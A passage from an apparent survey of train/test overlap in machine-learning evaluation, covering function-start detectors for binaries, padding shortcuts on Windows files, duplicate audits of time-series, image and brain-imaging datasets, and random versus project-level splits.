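Andriesse, Slowinska and Bos were the first researchers to question the corpus. In VUSec's 2017 paper *Compiler-Agnostic Function Detection in Binaries*, they found that ByteWeight did much worse in their tests than on its own corpus, and pointed to a large overlap between the corpus's training and test files. They also introduced Nucleus, a detector that uses no machine learning and no list of opening patterns. Nucleus disassembles the whole program and divides it into blocks of instructions that always run together. It treats any block that a call instruction points to as the start of a function, and follows the jumps between blocks to find the rest of that function. It then treats each connected group of leftover blocks as a function too.

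In 2021, Koo, Park and Kim measured that overlap in *A Look Back on a Function Identification Problem*. They normalised the roughly 146,000 functions in the 64-bit Linux files built with GCC. Only 17,600 of the normalised functions (12.1%) were distinct, so each occurred about eight times on average.

ByteWeight's evaluation used ten-fold cross-validation. When Koo and colleagues took one of the ten folds as the test set, 91.4% of its roughly 20,700 functions also occurred in the other nine. (They give the number of repeated functions as 19,800, but 18,900 would fit the percentage.) The familiar share *q* in the weighted-average formula above is therefore at least 0.91 for this fold, so a detector that failed on every new function could still find nine out of ten functions.

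Most of the duplicates come from a library called `libcoreutils.a`, which over a hundred of the coreutils programs share. It holds 776 functions in 257 object files. When a program uses one function from such a library, the linker copies in the whole object file, including every other function in it. For example, the command `yes`, which prints the same line until someone stops it, contains 98 functions from 16 object files when built at `-O1`. Most other coreutils programs contain many of the same functions.

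Unrelated functions can also become identical. Koo, Park and Kim give an example in *Revisiting Function Identification with Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the work. Of two functions from different binutils programs, one stores a line number and the other stores a setting, but both copy an integer into a variable, and after normalisation they are the same seven instructions. This kind of duplicate would occur in any collection of programs, so it is fair for a detector to benefit from it. The number of library copies, however, depends on the decision to take 104 programs from one package.

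The fold sizes show another form of overlap. Koo and colleagues' ten folds hold 516 files, from 129 programs each compiled at four optimisation levels. If the four builds of each program were always in the same fold, the number of files in every fold would be a multiple of four. In eight of the ten folds it isn't, so some programs must have had builds in both the training and the test data.

The shared library may also have made IDA look worse than it was. IDA deliberately omits functions it finds no way to reach from the rest of the program, and linking whole object files leaves many such functions in the program. Koo and colleagues found that IDA omitted about half the functions in `yes`. So some of the 266,672 functions it missed in Bao and colleagues' comparison were probably unused library code, which an analyst would have little reason to look at.

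### The same detectors on other programs

ByteWeight might still have been just as accurate on new functions, so 98.8% was not necessarily too high. To test this, Koo and colleagues built a second collection from 16 programs in SPEC CPU2017, a standard set for measuring processor speed, and four binaries from the web server nginx, the file server vsftpd and the encryption library OpenSSL. The SPEC programs include a compiler, a video encoder and a Perl interpreter. Using two compilers and four optimisation levels, this gave 152 files containing about 796,000 functions.

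They ran the published version of ByteWeight only on the files built with GCC, because it had not been trained on output from the other compiler, Clang. Its F1 score was 61.7%. When they retrained it on the SPEC programs and tested it by cross-validation, the score rose to 78.0%. They used a reimplementation of Shin and colleagues' network because the original code was unavailable. They trained it on the SPEC programs and tested it on the other four binaries, where fewer than 1% of the functions matched one in the training data. It scored 90.1% overall.

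The scores on GCC's output differ greatly by optimisation level:

| Level | ByteWeight as published | ByteWeight retrained | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | 94.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| `-O1` | 51.3% | 69.6% | 91.8% |
| `-O2` | 33.5% | 67.0% | 82.3% |
| `-O3` | 33.7% | 64.7% | 82.2% |
| All | 61.7% | 78.0% | 89.6% |

At `-O0`, even the published ByteWeight does well, because almost every function opens the same way, whatever the program. At higher optimisation levels, the openings depend more on what each function does. On the GNU corpus, ByteWeight could get many of these right because the same functions were in its training data. On the new programs, it found only 30% of the functions at `-O2`, and 61% of the starts it reported were wrong.

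Retraining recovered 16 of the 37 points that ByteWeight had lost. The new training data had both different programs and a newer version of GCC, so the gain combines the effects of both changes. The gain may be slightly larger than it looks, because crashes on three files left the second test with a smaller share of the easy unoptimised functions.

A change of toolchain can't explain the other 21 points, because the retrained ByteWeight was tested on binaries from the compiler version it had trained on and still scored below 70% at every optimisation level above `-O0`. The likelier explanation is that the GNU corpus was unusually easy because it contained so much repetition.

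The network lost much less. Its 90.1% is about eight points below Shin and colleagues' figure, though the comparison is rough because the implementation and both datasets changed. It also found 696 functions that IDA and Ghidra both missed, which it could not have done if it had only memorised its training functions. Of the 696, 623 were in OpenSSL, which contains a lot of hand-written assembly code whose functions begin in unusual ways.

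On the full collection, Ghidra scored 96.0%, IDA 93.4% and Nucleus 90.4%. Even these figures depend on which functions count as real. Koo and colleagues took their correct answers from each file's symbol table, which in one large program left out 13,380 real functions. Each of these that a detector found counted as a false positive. When Koo and colleagues counted such functions as real, Ghidra rose to 98.0% and IDA fell to 91.3%.

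### An accuracy of 99.99%

Koo and colleagues took the reimplementation from LEMNA, a 2018 project by Guo and colleagues on explaining neural networks' decisions. LEMNA reported an F1 score of 99.4% and an accuracy of 99.99% for the network. On their new programs, Koo and colleagues also obtained an extremely high accuracy, but the F1 score was only 90.1%.

The reason is that the network classifies every byte, and very few bytes begin a function. Suppose functions are 200 bytes long on average, so 100,000 bytes of code contain 500 starts. A detector that never reports a start is wrong about only those 500 bytes, which gives it an accuracy of 99.5%. All its correct decisions are true negatives, which the F1 score ignores.

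In the same example, an accuracy of 99.99% means ten errors. If all ten are missed functions, the F1 score is 99.0%, so the two figures for LEMNA are compatible. On the new test set, the network missed 11,198 of 80,532 functions and reported 4,034 false ones. That is about 95 errors for every 500 functions, almost ten times as many, but at 200 bytes per function the accuracy is still 99.9%, a drop of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

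### From Linux to Windows

Most of this work concerned Linux, whereas most malware runs on Windows. In their talk on *Padding Matters* (Springer, Schmitz and colleagues, 2025), a group at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences quote figures from the testing institute AV-TEST that put the Windows share at 97%. The paper tests eight detectors on Windows files.

Springer and colleagues rebuilt Shin and colleagues' network and trained it on the Windows part of the ByteWeight corpus. Its 17 programs include the archiver 7-Zip, the text editor Vim and several tools from the PuTTY family, all built with Microsoft's Visual Studio at four optimisation levels. The 64-bit half has 68 files containing 94,548 functions, of which only 19% are distinct after normalisation. In ten-fold cross-validation, the network scored 98.45% on these files and 96.29% on the 32-bit ones.

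These scores are probably higher because builds of the same program appear in both the training and test data. Springer and colleagues describe dividing the 68 files into ten nearly equal parts. Each part has about seven files, so the parts can't all consist of complete sets of four builds. If the files were assigned at random, the probability that a test file's three sibling builds were all in the same part, leaving none for training, is about one in 2,400. This is an inference from the description, which the fold assignments could confirm or refute if they were published.

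Springer and colleagues made an external test set, FuncPEval, from two programs. One is the main library of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based. Google had built it with Clang. The other is the file-encrypting part of the Conti ransomware, which they compiled themselves with Visual Studio 2022 from source code that leaked in 2022. With 32-bit and 64-bit versions of each, the set has 1,092,820 function starts, all but 1,384 of them in Chromium. After normalisation, the 64-bit version of Chromium shares only 176 functions with the training files.

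On 64-bit Chromium, the network scored 84.66%, almost 14 points below its cross-validation score. About 95% of the starts it reported were correct, but it missed 23% of the functions.

This looks like a fairly good result. The test program came from a different organisation and compiler, was about a decade newer, and shared almost no code with the training data. One could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned what function openings look like and was somewhat less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

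### The filler between functions

Springer and colleagues checked that explanation against the functions the network had found. For about 354,000 of them, the file recorded which instructions made up the opening. Only 39% of these openings, once normalised, also occurred in the training data, so the network was finding most functions by some other means.

They suspected the padding that keeps functions aligned. In the Chromium and Conti files, it was all `0xCC` bytes, the code for `int3`. A run of these bytes followed by a different byte is a very good sign of a function start, and a network that reads in both directions can use it.

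To test this, Springer and colleagues looked at up to 20 bytes before each function, skipped any that belonged to the previous function, and replaced every `0xCC` with a random value. The program never executes these bytes, so it behaves as before, and every function stays where it was. On the altered 64-bit Chromium, the network's score fell from 84.66% to 18.99%.

They repeated the test with the other detectors. XDA, which Pei and colleagues published in 2021, is a larger neural network that first learns to fill in hidden bytes of machine code and then trains on labelled functions. DeepDi, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, starts by decoding the instruction that would begin at each byte and uses a second kind of network to pick out the real ones. These are some of the F1 scores for the 64-bit files:

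| Detector | Chromium | Chromium, random padding | Conti | Conti, random padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues' network | 84.66% | 18.99% | 97.15% | 41.44% |
| XDA, retrained | 86.98% | 11.50% | 95.14% | 39.22% |
| DeepDi | 97.00% | 65.71% | 98.31% | 88.99% |
| IDA | 98.44% | 94.06% | 99.62% | 95.49% |
| Ghidra | 92.48% | 92.27% | 95.99% | 92.18% |
| Nucleus | 88.52% | 29.71% | 95.83% | 23.07% |

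An external test set can therefore share a build convention with the training data even if it shares no programs and no compiler. On Windows, for example, both Visual Studio and Clang put `0xCC` between functions. The move to Chromium changed almost everything except this padding, the feature the network depended on most, so the score fell by only 14 points. Changing the padding lowered the score by another 66 points.

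Whether the padding counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is used for. In ordinary Windows software the padding does mark function starts, so someone who only analyses such software can take 84.66% as a fair estimate. But malware makers can put anything in the gaps between functions without affecting how the program runs. Springer and colleagues cite a real example, wineloader, which has `0xC3`, the code for `ret`, between its functions. They can't tell whether its makers did this deliberately or used an unusual compiler.

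DeepDi held up much better than the other two learned detectors. Springer and colleagues think this is because it works with instructions instead of raw bytes. That is plausible, but DeepDi was also trained on different data, a mixture of Windows files from the compiler project LLVM and two SPEC collections. Its training code isn't public, so Springer and colleagues could not retrain it on the same 17 programs, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

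### What the network learned besides padding

The Conti results are hard to explain if the network only looks for padding. It scored 97.15% on 64-bit Conti, close to its cross-validation score, although Conti is ransomware and the training files are programs such as text editors. One likely reason is that Conti and the training files were both compiled with versions of Visual Studio, about ten years apart. If so, the drop on Chromium came mostly from the change of compiler rather than the change of program. But 64-bit Conti is only one program, with 662 functions.

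In the 32-bit version of Conti, only 43% of functions have any padding in front of them, yet the network found 89% of all functions. It must have recognised many by their own first instructions or by the way the previous function ended. After Springer and colleagues randomised the padding, the network found 53%, which is close to the 57% of functions that originally had no padding. The simplest reading is that it missed most of the padded functions and still found most of the others, though these totals don't show which functions it found.

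On Chromium, the network relied much more heavily on padding. In the 64-bit version, 28% of functions have no padding, but with random bytes in the gaps the network found only 11% of all functions. It seems to have learned from its training data that functions follow padding, which is also true of Clang's output, and what Visual Studio's functions look like, which helps much less with Clang's output.

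An obvious remedy is to randomise the padding in the training files too. Springer and colleagues tried this, and the retrained network gave these F1 scores:

| Test file | Normal padding | Random padding |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, 64-bit | 36.21% | 37.83% |
| Chromium, 32-bit | 0.91% | 3.06% |
| Conti, 64-bit | 75.20% | 76.25% |
| Conti, 32-bit | 79.28% | 79.17% |

They conclude that it is unclear whether the network can recognise function starts by anything except padding, but the Conti rows suggest that it can. The retrained network does about equally well with either kind of padding, so it no longer depends on `0xCC`, and it still scores between 75% and 79% on a program outside its training set. What it learned instead doesn't carry over to Clang's output. That isn't surprising, since it had only 17 programs from one compiler family to learn from. It might do better with a wider training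 set, though nobody has yet shown that it would.

XDA failed more completely. After training on files with random padding, it scored 2.17% or less on every version of 64-bit Chromium and Conti. But its validation scores during training were similar to those of the earlier version, which scored 93.66% on the 64-bit files of the ByteWeight corpus. A developer with only the validation data would have believed the retraining had worked.

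### Why Nucleus failed too

Nucleus fell from 88.52% to 29.71% on Chromium, although it has no training data from which to learn a shortcut. Springer and colleagues traced its errors to the disassembly. Nucleus uses a linear sweep, which decodes instructions one after another from the start of the code to the end. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so a mistake about where one begins can cause the next few to be decoded incorrectly.

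Ordinary padding causes no trouble, because each `0xCC` is a complete one-byte instruction. But suppose the last padding byte before the unoptimised `zero` becomes `0xB8`. That byte begins a five-byte instruction that puts a constant into `eax`, so the sweep takes the next four bytes, `push rbp` and `mov rbp, rsp`, as the constant. Nucleus then detects that other functions call an address in the middle of an instruction. It tries to repair this by moving the start of `zero` to the next instruction, which is four bytes too late.

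Nucleus also has a mode that follows jumps and calls instead of sweeping. That mode did little better, because one of its rules scans the skipped gaps for more code. When Springer and colleagues removed that rule, Nucleus reported fewer false starts but missed far more functions.

IDA had a similar but milder problem. On Chromium it found 99.80% of functions both before and after the change, but its precision fell from 97.11% to 88.95%, presumably because it misidentified some of the random bytes as code.

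A large drop after randomising the padding is therefore not enough to show that a detector had learned to rely on it. The case is stronger for the recurrent network and XDA, which don't disassemble anything and so can't fail in the way that Nucleus does. Most of the functions that the recurrent network found also had openings it had never seen. But random bytes, besides removing a clue, put sequences in front of each function that never occurred there in training, and these could themselves confuse a network. Replacing `0xCC` with a different constant filler would help to separate the two effects, and other experiments on the build process make similarly selective changes.

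### XDA on more varied Windows files

Liu, Saul and colleagues (2024), in *ASSEMBLAGE*, tested XDA on a wider variety of programs than just Chromium and Conti. Their system downloads open-source projects, builds them automatically with different compiler versions and settings, and records where each function lies. They used about 2,000 Windows files built from GitHub projects, many of which are student work or small utilities, and about 2,500 from vcpkg, a well-maintained collection of C++ libraries. The task was harder than in the padding experiment, because a detector had to find the end of each function as well as its start.

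Earlier work had reported F1 scores of 99% or more for this task. XDA scored 75% on the GitHub files and 81% on the libraries. IDA scored 47% and 86%.

Part of the difference between 99% and 75% probably comes from the labels rather than from unfamiliar programs. Springer and colleagues found a flaw in XDA's published training data. The ByteWeight corpus marks the end of a function at the first byte after it. If another function follows immediately, that byte is also the next function's start. XDA allows only one label per byte, and its training data kept the end label and dropped the start label. XDA therefore learned to merge adjacent functions, so that a function on bytes 2 to 4 and another on bytes 5 to 7 came out as one function on bytes 2 to 7.

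The XDA paper reported 99.4% on the 64-bit Windows files of the corpus. When Springer and colleagues scored the published model against those files' original labels, it reached 82.68%. When they added the flaw to those labels, it reached 97.81%. The training and test labels seem to have shared this mistake, so XDA scored higher by repeating it. With corrected labels and retraining, XDA scored 93.66%.

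If Liu and colleagues used the published model and ordinary labels, their results should be compared with 82.68%. By that comparison, XDA lost about two points on the libraries and eight on the GitHub files, instead of 18 and 24. XDA's score on the GitHub files may also be too low. IDA scored only 79% on those files even when Liu and colleagues gave it the debug files, which contain the positions of the functions. A tool given those positions should score close to 100%, so a problem with either the labels or the scoring rule must have caused many correct answers to be marked wrong.

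## Audits of published datasets for duplicates and shared sources

Koo and colleagues counted the duplicates in the ByteWeight corpus seven years after its release, using only the corpus itself. Anyone who publishes or uses a dataset can run the same kind of audit by checking whether the test set contains copies or relatives of the training examples.

### From exact copies to shared sources

Exact hashing is the step that takes the least computation. A hash function turns a sequence of bytes of any length into a short code. Identical sequences always get the same code, and different ones almost never do. The auditor hashes every training example, then looks for each test example's code among the training codes. A computer can store a missing measurement as any of several bit patterns, so identical recordings can get different codes. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues,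 2026), an audit of time-series datasets, replaced every missing value with the same marker before hashing.

Exact hashing misses any copy that differs by even one bit, so it treats a photograph saved at two sizes, or the function `zero` compiled at two optimisation levels, as two unrelated examples.

The second step is to remove differences that don't matter and then hash again. For compiled code this means comparing normalised functions, as Koo and colleagues did. Normalisation still misses the two builds of `zero`, because their instructions differ as well as their constants. It also creates false matches, because blanking out more detail makes more unrelated examples identical.

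The third step, near-duplicate search, finds pairs of examples that differ by no more than a set limit. For *E-Waste-Bench*, a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that changes little when someone resizes, recompresses or watermarks a picture. They counted two photographs as near-duplicates if their codes differed in at most six bits. For functions, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted reverse engineering, describes filters based on locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs a high chance of receiving the same code. The auditor then compares only examples with matching codes. This saves a lot of work, since checking every pair of the 762,129 distinct images behind E-Waste-Bench would take about 290 billion comparisons.

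Any similarity threshold misses some related images and matches some unrelated ones, and grouping the matches adds another problem. If each image is grouped with every image it resembles, a long chain of small differences can put pictures that look nothing alike in the same group. An early attempt by Lobandi and colleagues put 76,558 product shots with white backgrounds into a single group. They then chose one image as the centre of each group and admitted only images within six bits of it. This prevents chains, but an image close to two centres can join only one group, so it may end up on the opposite side of the split from some of its near-duplicates.

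Content alone can't show that two dissimilar examples have the same source, so the last step is to trace each example to its origin. The auditor reads the original study, looks for identifiers of people or recordings, and matches the examples to the raw files if they still exist. One dataset that Swelam and colleagues checked treats the readings from each semiconductor wafer's six sensors as six separate examples. Hashing found no duplicates, but the raw files showed that 690 wafers and 99 of the 104 production runs had readings in both the training and the test set. Tracing is the slowest step, and it fails when nobody recorded the source.

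### The UCR archive

The wafer dataset belongs to the University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series. The archive has 128 datasets, on subjects such as heartbeats, gestures and electricity use, and each has a fixed training and test set. Swelam and colleagues traced all of them to the studies that produced the data. AI agents read the original papers and drafted a record for each dataset, other agents checked the drafts against the sources, and the researchers settled the agents' disagreements.

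In 41 of the 128 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. In 17 of these, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. The other 24 have no exact copies, but their training and test sets share sources in a way that the task doesn't allow. Another 65 datasets lack the information needed to check. Eight contain artificial data, whose sources Swelam and colleagues did not assess, and seven contain different days or periods of one continuing process. The remaining seven, about 5% of the archive, have training and test sources known to be separate.

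Whether training and test data can share a source depends on the task. Two of the datasets contain gestures by the same four people wearing a smartwatch. One uses their first session for training and their second for testing, while the other uses two people for training and the other two for testing. Swelam and colleagues object to the first split because a gesture recogniser should work for new wearers. If the task were to identify the wearer, the first split would be right, because a classifier cannot identify people who are not in its training data.

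By contrast, the pigs in the audit's title must appear in both the training and test sets, because the archive's task is to identify which pig a recording came from. Researchers originally recorded the airway pressure of these 52 pigs to find out whether it could reveal bleeding. The test series come from later in the same recordings as the training series, so a classifier may be recognising the recording session rather than the animal.

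To see what exact copies are worth, Swelam and colleagues took MiniRocket, a widely used time-series classifier, and measured its accuracy separately on the copied test series and on the rest. The last column of this table applies the earlier formula for the optimism gap, *q*(*f* − *g*), to some of their figures:

| Dataset | Test series also in training | Accuracy on these | Accuracy on the rest | Effect on the score |
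|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-SF | 45.7% | 100% | 68.1% | +14.6 points |
| PowerCons | 37.2% | 100% | 99.1% | +0.3 |
| Crop | 16.4% | 99.2% | 72.2% | +4.4 |
| Worms | 13.0% | 100% | 70.1% | +3.9 |
| ElectricDevices | 2.7% | 36.5% | 75.2% | −1.0 |
| InlineSkate | 1.1% | 100% | 47.1% | +0.6 |

PowerCons has the largest share of copies in the UCR archive, 67 of its 180 test series, but they hardly affect the score because MiniRocket classifies nearly all the other series correctly too. Copies raise the score on Crop far more, though they make up a smaller share of its test set. The largest effect is in PEMS-SF, which belongs to a related archive of multichannel series. In nine of the 17 UCR datasets with copies, the copies make up less than 1% of the test set, so they can't change the score by as much as one point.

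In ElectricDevices, the copies lower the score. Most of them are days on which an appliance was simply on or off, so two unrelated appliances can produce the same series. Across the whole dataset, 54 groups of identical series have conflicting labels, so no classifier can label every series in them correctly. Any hash would flag these copies as duplicates, but they don't necessarily mean that the training and test sets share a household.

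The last column assumes that the copied series would be as hard to classify as the rest if the training set didn't contain them. They may be easier, for instance if they are the most typical members of their class. It is safer to remove the copies from the training set, retrain, and test again. Swelam and colleagues also did this, and accuracy fell on several datasets.

Near-duplicates may matter more than exact copies, and no one has counted them across the whole archive. In a dataset of silhouettes from two actors doing yoga, every training frame has a near-duplicate in the test set, although none has an exact copy there. The median distance between these near-duplicates is 2.09, compared with 23.8 for random pairs. Some datasets in the archive also share a source. Three come from the same pigs and three more from the same set of hand gestures, so an average over all 128 datasets covers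 fewer than 128 independent problems.

### A field with two main compilers

An audit can also cover a whole field by counting which sources its researchers use. *SoK* did this for 246 papers on AI-assisted reverse engineering published since 2015. GCC and Clang make up about 88% of reported compiler uses. The four standard optimisation levels, `-O0` to `-O3`, make up more than 94% of reported optimisation settings, and x86-family processors make up about 74% of reported targets. The most common software package is coreutils, with 19% of mentions, followed by OpenSSL with 13%. Coreutils also supplied most of the programs in the ByteWeight corpus.

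These percentages count mentions, not papers or binaries, which makes the field look somewhat narrower than it is. For example, if every paper used both GCC and Clang, and 27% also used Microsoft's compiler, GCC and Clang would still account for 88% of the mentions.

The figures also don't show that any particular test set overlaps with its training set. A researcher who trains on GCC's output and tests on Clang's adds to the 88% but has avoided compiler overlap. Splitting the functions at random leaves that overlap in place, even in a dataset built with five rare compilers. For a tool that will only ever analyse ordinary Linux software, a collection built with GCC and Clang may be quite representative.

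This narrowness limits what anyone can conclude from the literature as a whole. Ten papers reporting high scores on coreutils are much weaker evidence than ten papers on ten unrelated collections, for the same reason that ten functions from one project are weaker evidence than ten from different projects. The survey calls this a "corpus monoculture" and warns that larger collections of the same kind don't remove it. It also notes that most of the papers use custom datasets, so readers can't easily compare their scores, and anyone checking for overlap must start again with each dataset.

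### Pictures of 370 astronomical objects

In *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers*, Marinho (2026) trained networks to sort 370 objects into galaxies, globular clusters, nebulae and open clusters. Each object has three images, in blue, red and near-infrared light, so the 1,110 files contain at most 370 independent examples. When splitting the data, Marinho kept all the images of an object together and also grouped objects whose images overlap in the sky, so the 73 test objects form 61 independent units.

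An audit for duplicates and shared objects would have found nothing wrong with this split. The best network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, reached a balanced accuracy (the average recall across the four classes) of 87.4%. Guessing would give 25%. A second pretrained network reached 86.6%, and one that Marinho designed and trained from scratch reached 77.3%.

However, the pictures are between 5 and 120 arcminutes wide, and the width depends on the class. The median width is 5 arcminutes for galaxies and globular clusters, 15 for nebulae and 27 for open clusters. Marinho therefore trained two simple classifiers on no pixels, only five numbers, including the width of the picture, the size of a pixel and the object's size in the catalogue. A decision tree with three levels reached 73.5%, and logistic regression reached 72.1%. Marinho also blacked out the centre of each picture,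 where the object is, and retrained the networks. They still reached between 73% and 80%.

The size in the catalogue is a true property of the object, so part of the decision tree's success is legitimate. Nebulae and open clusters can extend well beyond the black square. Marinho also gave every picture the same width of 4 arcminutes, which lowered the three networks' scores to between 70% and 79%. But these pictures had only 16 × 16 distinct cells, so some of the loss must come from the blur. The experiments show that information other than the object's shape was enough for a fairly good score, but not how much of the 87.4% came from it.

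The test set is also too small to rank the networks. The two pretrained networks differ by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to 6.2. Even the differences of around ten points between them and the third network were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Brain scans, patients and error bars

Medical researchers have argued about these problems for longer than most researchers, because their datasets are small and often contain several records per person. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, warned that brain-imaging studies with 100 samples have error bars of about ±10 percentage points. The standard formula gives about the same margin for 100 independent examples when accuracy is near 50%. But researchers estimated the error from the spread between cross-validation folds, which is much too small because the folds share most of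 their training data.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, has since measured this on up to 1,850 tabular datasets. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on half of each dataset and checked whether the usual 95% interval contained the score on the other half. It did so only 55% of the time, or 70% with the multiplier from the *t* distribution. This test is slightly too strict, because the score on the other half is itself an estimate. If both estimates are equally noisy, even a perfect 95% interval for the true score would contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time, but that explains less than half of the shortfall.

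A separate dispute was about whether to split by record or by person. Saeb and colleagues argued for splitting by person whenever a clinic will use the classifier on new patients. Little replied that their argument relied on unstated assumptions, and restated it as three claims: future patients will always be new, a split by person correctly estimates the error on them, and a split by record is biased because the same people appear in both the training and test sets. The first claim is about how the classifier will be used, so nobody can settle it with statistics. The second requires the people held out for testing to resemble future patients, and a handful of volunteers may not.

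Some researchers now report results from splitting the data both by record and by subject. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of radiation injury in minipigs, describes using both splits as best practice, on the understanding that splitting by record overestimates performance and splitting by subject underestimates it. The study had 24 animals with three blood samples each. The two results give rough limits, but the true value may lie outside them because both come from the same 24 animals. Averaging over all 276 possible pairs of test animals makes the estimate steadier but adds no data from other animals.

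The effect of having the same person in both the training and test data also depends on how hard the task is. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three traits of young people from the strength of connections between brain regions, measured by scans. In a dataset of about 400 to 600 participants, they deliberately repeated 20% of the participants to imitate a mistake that can happen when merging files. Without the repeats, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.80 for age, 0.30 for a reasoning test and 0.01 for attention problems. With them, it rose by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.28 respectively, which made attention problems look moderately predictable.

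Relatives had a much smaller effect than copies. When Rosenblatt and colleagues allowed members of the same family on both sides of the split, correlations rose by at most 0.02, partly because most participants had no relatives in the data. Even in a subset of only twins, the increase was just 0.02 to 0.04, so two twins are evidently far less alike for this purpose than two copies of one scan.

In autism research, published estimates can be much higher than careful ones. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reports that the best entries in a blind challenge reached an AUC of about 0.80 on hidden data, and 0.72 on data from a site that the organisers added after the challenge. Some studies that combine brain scans with questionnaire answers report accuracies of 95% to 100%. Data shared between the training and test sets may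 not be the only reason. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, so answers to a questionnaire about behaviour may nearly reveal the diagnosis.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated their experiments on random subsets of 100, 200, 300 and 400 people. They conclude that small datasets make leakage worse, but some of their results show only that its effect becomes less predictable. When they predicted the reasoning score, allowing members of the same family in both the training and test sets changed the correlation by anything from −0.34 to +0.25 with 100 people, and from −0.12 to +0.13 with 400. Much of this range is probably the ordinary noise of comparing two different splits. By contrast, with 400 people, including 20% repeated participants raised the correlation by 0.21 to 0.33, even after Rosenblatt and colleagues took the median of ten runs.

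Roth gives clearer evidence that the gap from copies shrinks as datasets grow. Roth took 206 datasets in which one class was rarer than the other, drew subsets of different sizes from each, and added copies of examples from the rarer class. This is a common way to balance the classes, and it inflates the score if the copying comes before the split. The share of copies was the same at every size. The average inflation of the AUC fell steadily:

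| Rows in the dataset | Inflation of the AUC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 |
| 200 | 0.177 |
| 500 | 0.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 |

(Roth's descriptions conflict on whether copies ended up on both sides of the split. The size of the effect suggests that they did.)

The formula for the optimism gap explains the trend. The familiar share *q* stays the same, but with more rows to learn from, the classifier does better on new examples, so *f* − *g* shrinks. In another experiment, Roth copied test rows into the training set and compared six types of model. Naive Bayes, which can memorise very little, gained the least. At most levels of copying, decision trees without a size limit gained the most. The trees gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression did with 5% duplication, and 0.064 more with 30%.

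A large dataset is not necessarily safe. Most of Roth's datasets treat each row as an independent case, so adding rows adds independent information, but adding functions from the same ten projects does not. Roth leaves grouped data as an open question. In the phone recordings of Saeb and colleagues, the gap between the two kinds of split shrank as the dataset grew, but that growth came from adding people.

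### Overlap that did not change the score

Some of the faults an auditor can find are harmless. Textbooks warn against rescaling the whole dataset before splitting it, because the scale then depends partly on the test set. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) tested this on eight datasets and found that it changed the AUC by a negligible −0.008 percentage points on average. Replacing each category with the average label of its members across the whole dataset raised the AUC by 2.42 points, because this passes information about the test labels to the classifier. Roth found the same contrast on a far larger collection of datasets.

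Lobandi and colleagues audited nine public collections of electronic waste images, 87,830 images in total, and found that 42% were exact or slightly altered copies of other images in the same collection. Removing only the exact duplicates left 79,738 images, and 49% of these had a near-duplicate in another collection, mostly because three of the nine collections are versions or re-uploads of one another. A developer who trained on one of these three and tested on another would believe that the test set was external, even though it contained the training photographs.

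For their own benchmark, Lobandi and colleagues gathered new photographs from the web and kept near-duplicates on the same side of the split. Nearly every website still appears on both sides, so they checked whether the classifier did better on websites that had supplied more of its training images. Since some classes are harder than others, they also calculated the accuracy that each group's mix of classes would predict:

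| Training images from the same website | Websites | Test images | Accuracy (95% interval) | Predicted from classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 22 | 355 | 60.3% (40.0 to 73.3) | 60.7% |
| 100 to 999 | 40 | 2,559 | 71.1% (65.7 to 77.2) | 61.9% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 12 | 2,208 | 61.7% (53.0 to 69.7) | 63.5% |
| 10,000 or more | 6 | 4,639 | 62.0% (58.5 to 70.9) | 66.1% |

Accuracy relative to the prediction doesn't rise down the table, although it should if familiarity with a website helped. The kind of website seems to matter far more. The classifier got 84.7% right on pictures from a product catalogue and 42.1% on pictures from marketplaces and auctions.

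This is a null result with little power to detect an effect. The interval for the least familiar websites is 33 points wide, about what 33 independent images would give, although the group has 355. A ten-point advantage for familiar websites could easily go undetected. Only four of the 9,761 test images come from a website that supplied no training images, so the table can't show how the classifier would perform on new websites. Lobandi and colleagues call the result evidence against memorised sources, not a test on new sources.

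They had found near-duplicates of 37% of the test images and kept them out of the training set. As a more direct test, they also put these near-duplicates back and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against labels from human annotators, and by 3.0 points when measured against labels from an AI model.

The difference arises because an AI model had also labelled the training images. A classifier that memorises a near-duplicate repeats the model's label for it, right or wrong. That label will usually count as correct if the same model labelled the test set. If people labelled the test set, it counts as correct only as often as the model's labels match theirs, which was 66.2% of the time on this test set. The classifier already scored 64.3% without any near-duplicates, so copying labels could barely raise its score. An auditor would have found that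 the same 37% of images overlapped in either case, and would have had to retrain the classifier to tell whether the overlap raised its score by three points or not at all.

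## The same data split at random and split by project

An audit can find test examples that are related to training examples, but it doesn't measure how much they raise the score. To estimate that, a researcher trains and tests the same type of classifier twice on the same dataset. The first time, the dataset is split at random, so related examples end up in both the training set and the test set. The second time, each project's examples all go into the same set. Only the split changes, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much the shared projects raised the first one.

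The estimate is rough because holding out whole projects changes more than the overlap between training and test data. A random split gives the test set almost the same share of positive examples as the full dataset, but a few held-out projects may have a much higher or lower share. This affects the F1 score. Suppose a detector catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its F1 score is 0.57 if 17% of the functions are vulnerable and 0.48 if only 10% are. The held-out projects may also be harder or easier than the average project.

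Averaging over several choices of held-out projects reduces both problems, but retraining with new random seeds does not. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of when software needs more fuzzing (automated testing with unusual inputs), repeats its training 30 times for each project and warns that the 30 results are not independent observations because they all measure the same project.

### Vulnerable methods in Java

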